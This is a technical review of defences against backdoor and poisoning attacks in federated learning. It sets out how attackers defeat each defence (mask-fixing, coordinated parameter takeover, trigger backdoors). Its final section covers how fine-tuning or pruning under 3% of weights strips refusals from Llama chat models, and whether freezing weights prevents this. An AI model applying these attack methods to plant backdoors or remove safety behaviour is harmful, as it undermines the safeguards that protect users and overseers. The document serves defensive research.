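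The percentages are attack accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SparseFed's 4.6% means the attackers succeeded on 23 of their 500 images. A clean model with 90% test accuracy would give the attacker's label on about five or six of them by chance. SparseFed did clearly worse on CIFAR-100, where the attackers succeeded on 115 of 500 images. On FEMNIST the attack mostly failed, whether its accuracy was 2.86% or the 1.95% that the appendix gives for the same backdoor. The 2.86% happens to equal the share of malicious devices, 1,000 out of 35,000.

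Trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. It can miss attackers who change few parameters, because most of their entries are close to zero and fall in the middle of the range. Bulyan picks the updates closest to the others, then takes a trimmed mean of those. If attackers all send the same update, Bulyan tends to keep their updates, because those from honest devices with different data are far apart. In a smaller test with 100 attackers who did not collude, Bulyan with clipping held attack accuracy to 10%.

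The table gives the ℓ1 distance between each poisoned model and a model trained without the attack. SparseFed's distances are less than half those of any other defence, but distance predicts attack accuracy poorly in this table. On CIFAR-10, Bulyan ended further from the clean model than trimmed mean did, yet had lower attack accuracy. The table also doesn't report the distance between two clean runs, so some of the distance may be unrelated to the attack.

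Panda and colleagues also tried untargeted attacks, which aim to ruin the whole model. The attackers sent arbitrary vectors of the maximum permitted length. On FashionMNIST, which has ten classes, trimmed mean and Bulyan both ended with a test error of 90%, no better than guessing. SparseFed's test error was 20%.

The last experiment used a language model trained on Reddit comments. Attackers took part briefly, late in training, to teach it the sentence "people in athens are rude". SparseFed with a clipping limit of 3 didn't stop them from inserting this backdoor, and they did so slightly faster than against clipping alone. Panda and colleagues attribute the faster insertion to not having tuned k for this model. But once the attack stopped, honest training erased the backdoor much faster with SparseFed.

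### How much of the protection comes from selection?

In another CIFAR-10 table in the appendix, again with 10,000 devices and 200 attackers, the attack accuracy against SparseFed was 25.6%, or 128 of the 500 images. It was higher against the other defences here too, at 92.6% for Bulyan and 100% for trimmed mean.

Panda and colleagues don't explain the gap between 4.6% and 25.6%, but it is probably due to the learning-rate loophole. In a separate comparison, devices sent their raw gradients and the server applied the learning rate after clipping. Attack accuracy against SparseFed was 5.6%, which the table lists as 20 points lower than with SparseFed under ordinary federated averaging, so the ordinary version's figure was 25.6%. If the loophole is the cause, most of the difference depends on whether the server closes it, and a deployment that copied only the top-k step could have the higher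 attack accuracy.

Momentum is a bigger complication. SparseFed clears the momentum of every parameter it has just changed, whereas the clipping defence keeps all of its momentum, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of selection. When Panda and colleagues switched off momentum in the clipping defence, attack accuracy fell by 61 points to 4.6%, the same as in SparseFed's main result. Test accuracy also fell, to about 53%, which is too low for the model to be useful, but the result shows that removing momentum can make an attack fail, even without selection.

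Similarly, when they varied k in the raw-gradient setting, the attack failed at every value they tried, even when the server changed all 6.6 million parameters each round. In that case, the server clears all the momentum every round, and neither the attack nor the model trains properly. At smaller values of k, SparseFed stopped the attack while the model still learned well, so missing momentum can't be the whole explanation. A fairer test would compare SparseFed with a clipping defence whose momentum was reduced by a similar amount.

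Clearing momentum can even help an attacker. In the ten-device example, the server selects the honest parameters every round and clears their momentum, while the attacker's entry keeps its own. The attacker's stored value therefore grows from 0.1 to 0.29 to 0.56, and the server applies it in the third round instead of the fifth, when it would be applied without momentum. Panda and colleagues say they did not analyse how momentum affects robustness.

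The simulated devices also limit the evidence, as the paper acknowledges. Some experiments gave each device pictures of a single class, which is rare on real phones. This makes honest updates unusually different from one another, which weakens defences such as Bulyan that look for outliers, and may exaggerate SparseFed's lead over them. It should also make SparseFed less effective, since selection works best when honest devices agree on which parameters to change. The FEMNIST result is more reassuring here because its devices held real people's handwriting in several classes.

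### The FetchSGD variant

SparseFed makes the change to the model sparse, but each device still has to upload its full update, because the server can't find the largest entries of the average without it. For a network of 6.6 million parameters, that is 6.6 million numbers per device per round. Federated systems usually reduce uploads by having devices train for several passes before each one, but this introduces the learning-rate loophole.

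FetchSGD, an existing method for reducing this traffic, has each device compress its clipped gradient into a count sketch, a small table of running totals. A fixed random rule assigns each parameter to a few cells, and the device adds the parameter's entry to those cells with a plus or minus sign. Many parameters share a cell, but small entries with random signs tend to cancel, so the server can estimate the large ones. The server can also average the tables like ordinary updates and apply momentum and error feedback to them directly before it extracts the k largest entries.

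In the CIFAR-10 tests by Panda and colleagues, this cut communication by a factor of ten. They measured protection by the number of images the attackers flipped per training image they held. With k = 50,000, attacks that lowered the model's test accuracy by no more than about 5% flipped about 0.05 images per image held, compared with about 0.5 against clipping alone. For 100 attackers with five images each, that is about 25 flipped images instead of 250.

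Panda and colleagues say the variant inherits SparseFed's guarantees because FetchSGD provably approximates top-k selection. But the server recovers only estimates of the entries, so any bound would also have to include the sketch's error.

### Later tests by other groups

Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, tested SparseFed against a new backdoor attack that used a small visual trigger. Four of the 20 devices were malicious, and on CIFAR-10 the server could change 10,000 parameters per round. The attack succeeded on 76.75% of triggered images after 25 rounds and on 99.75% after 100. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of photographs, it reached 82.77% after 100 rounds, although by then the model had barely learned its ordinary task, classifying only 11% of clean images correctly. Fang and Chen suspect that SparseFed failed to filter out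 some of the parameters the backdoor needed because the attack's updates weren't especially small.

These results don't directly contradict the original ones. A fifth of the devices in Fang and Chen's test were malicious, ten times the share in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Under the same clipping limit, the attackers could therefore have pushed ten times as hard on any one parameter. Fang and Chen also don't mention using a clipping limit, and SparseFed would probably fail without one.

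The attackers' goal may matter as much. In the original experiments, the attackers tried to make the model mislabel ordinary photographs and digits. Honest devices held similar images with the correct labels, so honest training counteracted the attack. No honest device holds images with the attacker's trigger, so honest training doesn't directly counteract a trigger backdoor, and the attacker's stored entries are less likely to cancel. This would also fit the Reddit result, since few users will have written about people in Athens. If this is right, SparseFed's low attack accuracies are little evidence that it stops trigger backdoors, even when only 2% of devices are malicious.

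SparseFed has also trailed rivals in a test of how well models keep their ordinary accuracy under attack. *Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation* (2024) compared it with three other defences on data that varied between devices, at several shares of attackers. One of them, SignGuard, did significantly better than SparseFed, and LASA, which the paper introduces, did better still. The LASA researchers were promoting a rival defence and Fang and Chen were promoting an attack, so both groups had a reason to want SparseFed to fail, while Panda and colleagues had a reason to want it to succeed.

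*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a neutral benchmark, doesn't include results for SparseFed, but it does cover the defences SparseFed was compared with. On CIFAR-10, with 100 devices, 10% of them malicious, and attackers taking part repeatedly, a fixed trigger pattern reached 58.2% attack accuracy under plain averaging, 48.9% under clipping and 82.6% under trimmed mean. So clipping alone and trimmed mean seem to be weak defences against a sustained attack. But when the attackers appeared in only one round and scaled up their updates, clipping cut attack accuracy from 99.4% to zero.

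Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others, held the repeated attack to 5.1% in the same benchmark. In the SparseFed experiments, Krum couldn't train a model, because keeping one update per round meant learning from five images of one class. Dao and colleagues, by contrast, gave each device up to 500 images and started from an already trained model. The ranking of defences can evidently depend heavily on how researchers set up the devices.

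In *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences, every defence worked better against model poisoning when all devices held similar data. When the data differed, average accuracy was around 66% with clipping and about 80% with the best defence.

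## Does it help to confine each participant to its own part of the model?

In SparseFed, every participant can send updates to every parameter, and the server restricts which parameters change only after averaging those updates. Lockdown, which Huang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, applies the restriction earlier by having each device train only the parameters in its own mask. In one CIFAR-10 test, Lockdown cut attack accuracy from 86.4% to 3.4%, but attackers who refused to update their masks raised it back to 86.3%.

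### How Lockdown works

Huang and colleagues first tried a simpler idea, which was to finish training and then prune the parts of the model that seemed responsible for the backdoor. This worked on a model trained in one place. On a federated model, attack accuracy fell to about 30% only after they had pruned so much that clean accuracy dropped by about 35 points. The backdoor parameters looked statistically much like the honest ones, so the pruning method couldn't pick them out. Lockdown tries to keep the two apart during training:

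1. *Starting mask.* All devices begin with the same random mask, which covers a quarter of the parameters.
2. *Regrowth.* Each device computes a gradient on its own data and adds the parameters with the largest entries to its mask, as many as it dropped in the previous round.
3. *Training.* The device trains only the parameters inside the mask.
4. *Pruning.* It drops the parameters with the smallest values from the mask.
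5. *Averaging.* The server combines the results from all M devices: θ ← θ − (1/M) Σ mᵢ ⊙ (θ − θᵢ), where θᵢ is the model that device i sends back.
6. *Final vote.* After the last round, the server sets a parameter to zero if too few masks include it. With 40 devices, the threshold was 20.

The final vote is essential because the masks alone only slow an attack down. Suppose four attackers out of 40 devices are the only ones with a certain parameter in their masks, and they always train it to 1. The server divides by 40, so the parameter moves from 0 to 0.1 in the first round and a tenth of the remaining distance to 1 in each later round. It passes 0.9 after 22 rounds, well within the 200 rounds that the experiments lasted. The vote removes the parameter because fewer than 20 devices have it in their masks. For the same reason, the vote would also remove a parameter that was useful only to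 15 honest devices with unusual data.

By default, the masks of different devices are nearly identical. In each round a device swaps at most 0.01% of a layer's parameters, and this rate falls to zero by the end of training. Over 200 rounds the swaps add up to about 1% of the layer, or 4% of a mask that covers a quarter of it. Two devices therefore share at least nine-tenths of their masks, and Lockdown depends on the backdoor ending up in the few parameters they don't share. Huang and colleagues found an example in one trained model, where a single filter in the last convolutional layer contributed most to the attacker's chosen label. That filter was in an attacker's mask but not in an honest device's.

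Without any swapping, all the masks stay the same and the vote has nothing to remove. In that case, attack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with uneven data was 85.3%, about as high as with no defence.

### Lockdown's results

In the main experiments, four of the 40 devices were malicious, and each put a trigger on half of its images. The table shows results for the case where the devices held different mixes of images.

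| Dataset | Attack accuracy, plain averaging | Attack accuracy, Lockdown | Clean accuracy, plain averaging | Clean accuracy, Lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 87.9% | 15.6% | 89.2% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 3.4% | 88.8% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.8% | 2.5% | 67.7% | 63.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 96.5% | 3.1% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

The Tiny-ImageNet result is weak evidence, because the model had barely learned its ordinary task even without a defence. On CIFAR-10, Krum held attack accuracy to 11.1%, but its clean accuracy was only 43.4%. Lockdown also held attack accuracy to 2.0% against both a trigger split between several attackers and a faint wave pattern. It needed norm clipping as an extra step against attackers who scaled up their updates.

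Poisoning more data didn't help the attackers much. When data was spread unevenly across devices, attack accuracy was 7.6% when attackers poisoned 5% of their images and 3.3% when they poisoned 80%. Huang and colleagues explain that heavier poisoning makes the attackers' masks less like those of honest participants, so the final vote filters out more of the backdoor. Attackers may therefore do slightly better by poisoning less, although this pattern didn't appear when all devices held similar data.

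Huang and colleagues also designed two attacks against their own defence. In the first, FixMask, attackers keep the starting mask for the whole run. Honest participants' masks barely change from it, so the final vote keeps nearly everything the attackers trained. Attack accuracy was 63.5% with similar data on every device and 86.3% with uneven data. This weakness seems fixable, because raising the initial swap rate from 0.01% to 10% reduced attack accuracy with uneven data to 4.6% and lowered clean accuracy by only about one point.

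In the second attack, Omniscience, attackers know which parameters will survive the vote and train only those. It reached 44.7% with similar data, and Huang and colleagues say that Lockdown can't defend against it. For uneven data, the paper lists the same three figures as for FixMask, which looks like a copying error. Attackers would need to know the other devices' masks or the final result, and an ordinary participant wouldn't have that information.

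Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) argue in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* that defences which only reduce the influence of malicious updates can't completely remove the effect of an attack. They include Lockdown among these defences. Their own defence instead discards whole updates that point in an unusual direction.

### LASA: trimming each update, then checking each layer

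*Achieving Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning via Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation*, from the same group, describes LASA, which tries to remove malicious updates as well as shrink them. The server first sets the smallest 30% of entries in each device's update to zero. Then, for each layer, it measures the length of each device's update and the share of its non-zero entries that are positive. If either number is too many standard deviations from the median, the server leaves that device out of the average for that layer, but the device can still contribute to other layers.

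The tests used untargeted attacks, so they don't show whether LASA stops backdoors. With a quarter of the devices malicious, average accuracy over eight attacks on CIFAR-10 was 88.55% for LASA, 85.66% for its closest rival, SignGuard, and 53.14% for plain averaging. SparseFed scored 53.65%, almost the same as plain averaging. This makes comparisons with SparseFed doubtful, because a tight clipping limit should have made some difference against the cruder attacks.

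LASA's good results owe very little to the restriction. On a set of six tests, average accuracy was:

| Parts of LASA in use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trimming alone | 71.40% |
| Length and sign checks, no trimming | 86.16% |
| All three | 86.29% |

Trimming added 0.13 points to the result from the two checks alone. The paper justifies trimming with a theoretical bound on the attack's effect. This bound shrinks when trimming removes enough of an update's squared length. But an attacker can send an update in which 30% of the entries are already zero, so that trimming removes nothing.

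### FL-PLAS: keeping the last layers at home

*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the network by layer, at the same point for every device. The first part, a feature extractor, turns an image into a list of useful features, and the second, a classifier, turns those features into a label. Each device trains both parts but uploads only the extractor. The server averages the extractors and sends the result back, and each device keeps its own classifier.

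The idea came from a small experiment on handwritten digits. Zhang and colleagues trained one clean network and one with a backdoor, then swapped their extractors and classifiers. The attack worked on every triggered image when the classifier was backdoored, even if it was paired with a clean extractor. With a clean classifier, only 10% of triggered images got the attacker's label, about the share that belonged to that class anyway.

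FL-PLAS doesn't compare devices with one another, so it doesn't rely on an honest majority. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 90% of the devices malicious:

| Test | Attack accuracy, plain averaging | Attack accuracy, FL-PLAS | Clean accuracy, plain averaging | Clean accuracy, FL-PLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, trigger | 100% | 10% | 97% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger | 35% | 5% | 65% | 76% |
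| CIFAR-100, trigger | 49% | 1% | 34% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, green cars labelled as birds | 46% | 0.4% | 76% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, rare aircraft images labelled as trucks | 84% | 47% | 69% | 75% |

These figures are averages over the honest devices' own models, because FL-PLAS never produces one complete shared model. That suits a phone that adapts to its owner, but a company that wanted to give new users a complete model would still need a classifier.

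The last row of the table suggests that the shared layers can carry part of a backdoor. In principle, an attacker could train the extractor to give triggered images the same features as ordinary pictures of trucks, and an honestly trained classifier would then label them as trucks. The digit experiment doesn't rule this out, since its backdoor wasn't designed to work through the extractor.

The result also depends on exactly where the boundary lies. In another CIFAR-10 test with 90% malicious devices, sharing 11 layers gave an attack accuracy of 10.9%, and sharing 12 gave 36.9%, about as bad as sharing the whole model. Zhang and colleagues say that the boundary has to be worked out for each network. Attackers can also look for the important layers, as in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning* (2026).

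### How attackers can take over a parameter

Many federated systems have devices send only their largest entries to save bandwidth. Jin and colleagues point out that this lets attackers corrupt the choice of entries as well as their values. The danger comes from how the server averages the values. If only four devices send a value for some parameter, the server may divide by four rather than by the total number of devices, so that rarely chosen parameters are still updated at a normal speed.

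Suppose two of 100 devices are malicious. Every honest device that sends a given parameter pushes it down by 0.1, and each malicious device pushes it up by 1.

| Honest senders | Malicious senders | Malicious share of senders | Change if the server divides by senders | Change if the server divides by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 2 | 2% | −0.078 | −0.078 |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | +0.45 | +0.018 |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | +1 | +0.02 |

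Two attackers in a hundred have full control of a parameter that nobody else sends. In general, if h is the average honest value, a is the average malicious value and f is the malicious share of senders, then the server's result is off by f(a − h). Jin and colleagues square this error and add it up over the model, which gives

ρ ≤ ε² Σ fₚ²

where ρ is the total squared error, fₚ is the malicious share for the block of parameters p, and ε limits how far a malicious value can be from the honest average. The formula breaks down in the most worrying case, because with no honest senders there is no honest average to compare with.

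Attackers who all send the same blocks gain more influence over them when each device sends fewer blocks. In an example with 100 devices, ten of them malicious, and a model with 1,000 blocks, honest devices choose blocks at random and the attackers all choose the same ones. If each device sends 500 blocks, a targeted block has about 45 honest senders, and the attackers make up 18% of its senders. If each device sends only ten blocks, a targeted block has 0.9 honest senders on average, and the attackers make up around 92%.

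### SafeSparse's two checks

Jin and colleagues' defence, SafeSparse, still divides by the number of senders, but first tries to exclude malicious devices.

The first check compares masks, using the measure of overlap that Jin and colleagues used to compare honest devices. The server averages each device's overlap with all the others and excludes any device whose average is below 0.6 times the midpoint between the highest and lowest averages.

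This could miss attackers who coordinate. Suppose eight of 20 devices are malicious and all eight send the same blocks, so their overlap with each other is 1. If their overlap with honest devices is 0.2, and honest devices overlap with each other by 0.5, then an attacker's average overlap with the other 19 devices is 0.49 and an honest device's is 0.37. The attackers therefore look more normal than the honest devices, and because both averages are above the cut-off of 0.26, the server excludes nobody.

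The second check has a better chance of catching them. It compares whether devices push their shared parameters up or down, and excludes clusters of devices that agree unusually often. In Jin and colleagues' data, malicious devices agreed with each other much more than honest ones did. But a cluster must contain at least a fifth of the devices, or four out of 20, so three attackers could not form one by themselves.

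In the paper's own tests, SafeSparse's performance depended heavily on this minimum. With eight attackers, it mostly kept working when a cluster needed at least eight devices. When a cluster needed nine, CIFAR-10 accuracy under three of the four attacks fell to between 9% and 14%, roughly the same as guessing. A defender therefore has to set the minimum below the number of attackers without knowing that number. Jin and colleagues tested attacker shares from 20% to 40%, all large enough for the default minimum.

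Within that range, SafeSparse performed well. With 40% of devices malicious and uneven data, its accuracy was 91% to 93% on FashionMNIST and 65% to 75% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack. Jin and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 25.7%, and several existing defences failed under some attacks.

However, the experiments barely test the weakness that motivated the defence. The attackers flipped labels, sent noise, scaled up their updates or pushed against the honest gradient, but none deliberately targeted blocks that honest devices ignore. Devices also sent half of their parameters, whereas Jin and colleagues say real systems often cut traffic by more than 99%, the level of compression at which corrupted masks should do the most damage. Relaxing the mask check to a third of its normal cut-off lowered average accuracy by about two points on FashionMNIST and three on CIFAR-10, and raised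 it slightly on CIFAR-100, so the sign check probably provided most of the protection.

### Who should choose the mask?

| Defence | Who chooses the parameters | What the server divides by |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFed | The server, after averaging | All devices in the round |
| Lockdown | Each device | All devices |
| LASA | The server, separately for each update | Devices that pass the layer's checks |
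| FL-PLAS | The designer, before training | All devices in the round, weighted by data |
| SafeSparse | Each device | Devices that sent the parameter and passed the checks |

A boundary that the designer fixes before training, as in FL-PLAS, is the hardest for an attacker to influence, because no update can move it. When the server uses the averaged updates to choose which parameters can change, attackers have some influence, but clipping limits it. LASA's server also chooses, but it keeps the largest entries in each device's update, so a malicious device has almost as much control as if it had chosen the mask itself.

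Letting each device choose its own parameters has practical advantages. Lockdown cut traffic from 2.10 to 0.525 gigabytes per round because devices sent only a quarter of the model, whereas SparseFed doesn't reduce uploads. A device with unusual data can also keep the parameters it needs, even if most other devices don't need them.

The averaging rule may matter more than who chooses the parameters each device can change. If the server divides the summed updates for a parameter by the total number of devices, leaving that parameter out counts as an update of zero, so two attackers in a hundred can't move it far in one round. The same rule slows learning from two honest devices whose owners write in a rare script, for example, and Lockdown's final vote would delete what those devices had learned. Dividing only by the number of devices that sent an update for the parameter helps the honest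 pair and the attackers equally, and the server can't distinguish them by their masks alone.

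## Does freezing safety-related parameters keep a fine-tuned language model safe?

Fine-tuning services can freeze the parameters that seem to produce a language model's refusals and train the rest, which is the opposite of the policy used by SparseFed and Lockdown. In published tests, this usually reduced the damage from harmless training data without preventing it, and it worked less well when the data included harmful examples.

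### Finding the parameters

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights that matter for refusals and for little else. They studied two chat models, Llama2-7B-chat and Llama2-13B-chat, and gave each weight w the score

|w × ∂L/∂w|

where L is the model's loss on a given answer. The score estimates how much the loss would change if someone set that weight to zero.

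The score is a rough estimate. In the four-parameter model from earlier, the parameters are 1, 2, −1 and 1 and the gradient is (4, 6, 2, 2), so the scores are 4, 12, 2 and 2. Setting each parameter to zero in turn changes the loss by 2, 6, 2.5 and 1.5. The score correctly ranks w₂ first, but it ranks w₁ above w₃ even though w₃ matters slightly more.

Wei and colleagues computed the scores on 420 harmful instructions paired with refusals, and again on ordinary instructions and answers. They took the weights with the highest scores on refusals and left out any that also scored highly on ordinary answers. Suppose four weights score 9, 7, 2 and 1 on refusals and 8, 1, 9 and 1 on ordinary answers. If the cut-off is the top two in each list, only the second weight, which scored 7 and 1, counts as safety-related.

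Removing the overlap matters because a model has to understand a request and write a sentence to refuse it. When Wei and colleagues set the weights ranked most important for refusals to zero, the 7B model's average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58% to about 35%. After they removed the overlap, zeroing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a response without a typical refusal phrase, so a nonsensical answer would count as a success too.

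They also tried a common alternative, training a simple classifier on the activity of each attention head (a component that moves information between words). For more than half of the heads, the classifier could tell harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the most accurate classifiers broke the refusals less cleanly than removing the weights they had found by scoring. Evidently, a component can carry information about harm without causing the model to refuse.

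Other researchers look for larger units. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a continuous range of layers matters most for safety in chat models, and describes a general method for finding that range in a given model.

### Wei and colleagues' freezing experiment

If removing a small set of weights destroys a model's refusals, freezing those weights during fine-tuning might preserve the refusals. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B-chat. They froze different shares of its weights, starting with those that scored highest for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the model 100 harmful instructions.

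| Share of weights frozen | Attack success, 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that freezing was effective only with 10 fine-tuning examples and more than half of the weights frozen. Even then, the model followed 23 of the 100 harmful instructions, so "effective" is generous. With 100 examples, freezing two-thirds of the weights only reduced the number of harmful instructions the model followed from 94 to 89.

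In the row for 9.6%, freezing made almost no difference, even though the frozen group probably included nearly all the weights whose removal had destroyed the refusals. Those weights made up only about 3% of the model and came from roughly the top 5% of safety scores. They may be necessary for refusals, but keeping them unchanged isn't enough to preserve refusals.

The choice of weights may have made freezing look slightly worse than it could be. The frozen shares appear to be 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 70% of the weights that Wei and colleagues scored, which suggests that they didn't exclude weights that also matter for ordinary ability. Some of the frozen weights would then have had little to do with safety in particular. But this could hardly explain a failure this large, because freezing failed even with 67.3% of the model frozen.

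### How training gets around frozen weights

Wei and colleagues suggest, following an earlier hypothesis, that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways that bypass the original safety mechanism. To see how this could happen, suppose a model refuses whenever the score r = 3h − 1 is above zero. Earlier layers compute h, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. A harmful request scores 2, so the model refuses it.

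The defender now freezes the 3 and the 1. Fine-tuning can still change the earlier layers so that h is only 0.2 for harmful requests. The score is then −0.4 and the model answers, even though the frozen numbers have not changed. Fine-tuning could also change later layers so that r no longer affects the output.

Wei and colleagues didn't look inside the fine-tuned models for such pathways, so this remains a hypothesis. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) provides some indirect support. Its method, ABS-Align, compares a model's activity on pairs of very similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and treats the neurons whose activity differs most as safety neurons. It switches these neurons off in stages while training the model on about 2,000 examples to keep refusing without them, then switches them all back on.

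The resulting models depended much less on the original neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko attacked them by finding and deleting safety neurons, and scored the answers from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a fully useful harmful answer). The attack's score fell from 0.81 to 0.11 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.74 to 0.33 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On Gemma-2-2B-IT it fell from 0.71 to 0.23, but only to 0.52 when they trained the model the same way without switching off any neurons.

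So a model can learn to refuse through neurons it didn't previously rely on, with fairly little training. It can probably learn to comply through new neurons just as easily. However, ABS-Align is no evidence that a model will stay safe through fine-tuning. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested attacks that deleted neurons, altered the model's internal activity or reworded prompts, but they explicitly excluded adversarial fine-tuning from the threats they considered.

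ABS-Align could make freezing harder, because if refusals depend on more of the network, a defender would have to freeze more of it to protect them. But fine-tuning might also have to change more of the network to remove them. Nobody has shown which effect is larger.

### Freezing a band of layers

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* introduces SPPFT, the layer-freezing method mentioned earlier, and concludes that it preserves the model's safety mechanism.

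Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, retested SPPFT on four models. They fine-tuned each on three harmless tasks: labelling the sentiment of sentences, sorting news stories and solving school maths problems. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful prompts that an automatic classifier marked as unsafe. The figures are averages over the three tasks.

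| Model | Harmful score, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful score, SPPFT | Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Task accuracy, SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 25% | 85% | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 20% | 87% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 37% | 86% | 74% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42% | 20% | 91% | 84% |

SPPFT cut the harmful score by 43% to 69%, but every model still gave unsafe answers at least a fifth of the time. Much of the lost accuracy came from the maths problems, where Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 71% to 38%. Peng and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, so they had little reason to find the best settings for SPPFT.

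These results look much better than those of Wei and colleagues, who froze far more scattered weights to less effect. Both groups trained on harmless data, so a deliberate attack can't explain the difference, but the kind of data might. Alpaca teaches a model to carry out whatever instruction it receives, which may weaken refusals more directly than teaching it to label sentences does.

A later test supports this explanation. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, the WSR-Tune paper, froze the safety-related weights found by Wei and colleagues' method while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths problems. This lowered the average attack success rate from 20.8% to 15.8%. So freezing scattered weights can help somewhat on a narrow task, even though it did almost nothing against 50 or 100 Alpaca examples.

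The layout of the frozen weights may matter too. When they are scattered, every layer also contains weights that can change, so training can alter the calculation in each one. When they form a band, the calculation inside the band stays the same, and training can only change what goes into the band and what later layers do with the result. Those changes were still enough to stop the refusal in the small example above, but they give training fewer ways to do so.

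The results therefore don't really conflict. In both cases, freezing reduced the damage by an amount that depended on the data, but the model still ended up less safe than it was before fine-tuning. A direct comparison would require freezing a band of layers and training on Alpaca with Wei and colleagues' settings.

### Freezing combinations of weights

WSR-Tune's developers think earlier methods fall short because they freeze individual weights, while refusals depend on combinations of weights. Suppose a neuron has two input weights, 3 and 1, and both its inputs are always 1 on harmful prompts, so its output is 4. If the defender freezes the first weight, training can still change the other from 1 to −3, which reduces the output to zero.

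The defender could instead describe the same two weights by their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, and freeze only the sum. Training could then change the weights to 1 and 3, but the output on harmful prompts would stay at 4, as it would if both weights were frozen. The difference could still be adjusted to fit the customer's task. The protection still depends on the inputs. If earlier layers changed them from 1 and 1 to 1 and 0, the output would drop to 1.

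WSR-Tune does this for whole weight matrices. It runs the model on harmful prompts with refusals and collects the inputs to each layer in a matrix H. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the directions in which those inputs are largest:

H Hᵀ = U Σ Uᵀ

WSR-Tune expresses the weight matrix W in terms of a set of directions, the columns of U, as W̃ = WU. It freezes the 10% of entries in W̃ with the largest gradients on refusals and trains the rest.

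The developers tested this only with harmless training data, such as maths, medical questions and news stories. They attacked the models only after training, using harmful requests, both plain and rewritten by three automatic methods designed to get past refusals. The table shows average attack success and maths accuracy for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on maths problems.

| What training left unchanged | Attack success | Maths accuracy |
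|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.78% | 41.17% |
| Individual weights with large gradients on refusals | 9.17% | 40.41% |
| Combinations of weights (WSR-Tune) | 6.90% | 38.99% |

Most of the improvement came from freezing individual weights. Switching to combinations lowered attack success by only another 2.3 points, and much of this gap could be chance. The developers repeated the WSR-Tune run after reordering the rows of W̃ and flipping some of their signs. This only relabels the numbers, so apart from rounding, the frozen entries and the training should have been the same, but attack success was 8.38% instead of 6.90%.

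Stronger evidence comes from another version of Llama-2-7B, which had received extra safety training. Ordinary fine-tuning left it with an attack success rate of 53.8%. Freezing 10% of individual weights reduced this to 34.0%, and freezing 50% reduced it to 18.4%. WSR-Tune reached 14.7% with only 10% frozen. So combinations can be clearly better, but the size of the advantage varies a lot between models.

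The new coordinates only partly separate safety from ordinary ability. The developers measured how much of the model's activity fell in the frozen directions, using examples that played no part in building the method. With individual weights, the frozen part covered 32% of the activity on safety examples and 29% on maths problems. With combinations, it covered 53% on safety examples and 36% on maths problems. Training on maths can therefore still affect much of what the model uses for refusals.

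Fine-tuning did less damage to newer models, so WSR-Tune had less to prevent. Ordinary fine-tuning left Qwen-2.5-7B with an average attack success rate of 3.6% and Gemma-2-9B with 5.4%, and WSR-Tune lowered these rates to 2.7% and 5.0%. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

The same comparison included SN-Tune, which the developers describe as freezing safety-critical neurons, limited to at most 1% of the parameters. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing 1% of a model shouldn't make it that much less safe. The gap probably comes from another part of SN-Tune or from how the developers set it up, so the result is weak evidence about freezing.

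Results from different papers are also hard to compare, so comparisons within a single paper are more reliable. WSR-Tune's developers found that Llama-2-7B-Chat refused every plain harmful request after ordinary fine-tuning on a set of maths problems. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same problems and found that it gave unsafe answers to 52% of the harmful requests in their test. Its maths accuracy was 41% in one paper and 71% in the other. The groups used different prompts and ways of judging answers, but that can't explain the gap in maths accuracy.

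### Limiting weights and activations together

Peng and colleagues argue that defences also need to control a model's activations, the numbers that pass between layers as it processes a prompt. They consider one layer with weights W₀ and input h₀ before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes these by ΔW and Δh, the output changes by approximately

Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW h₀)

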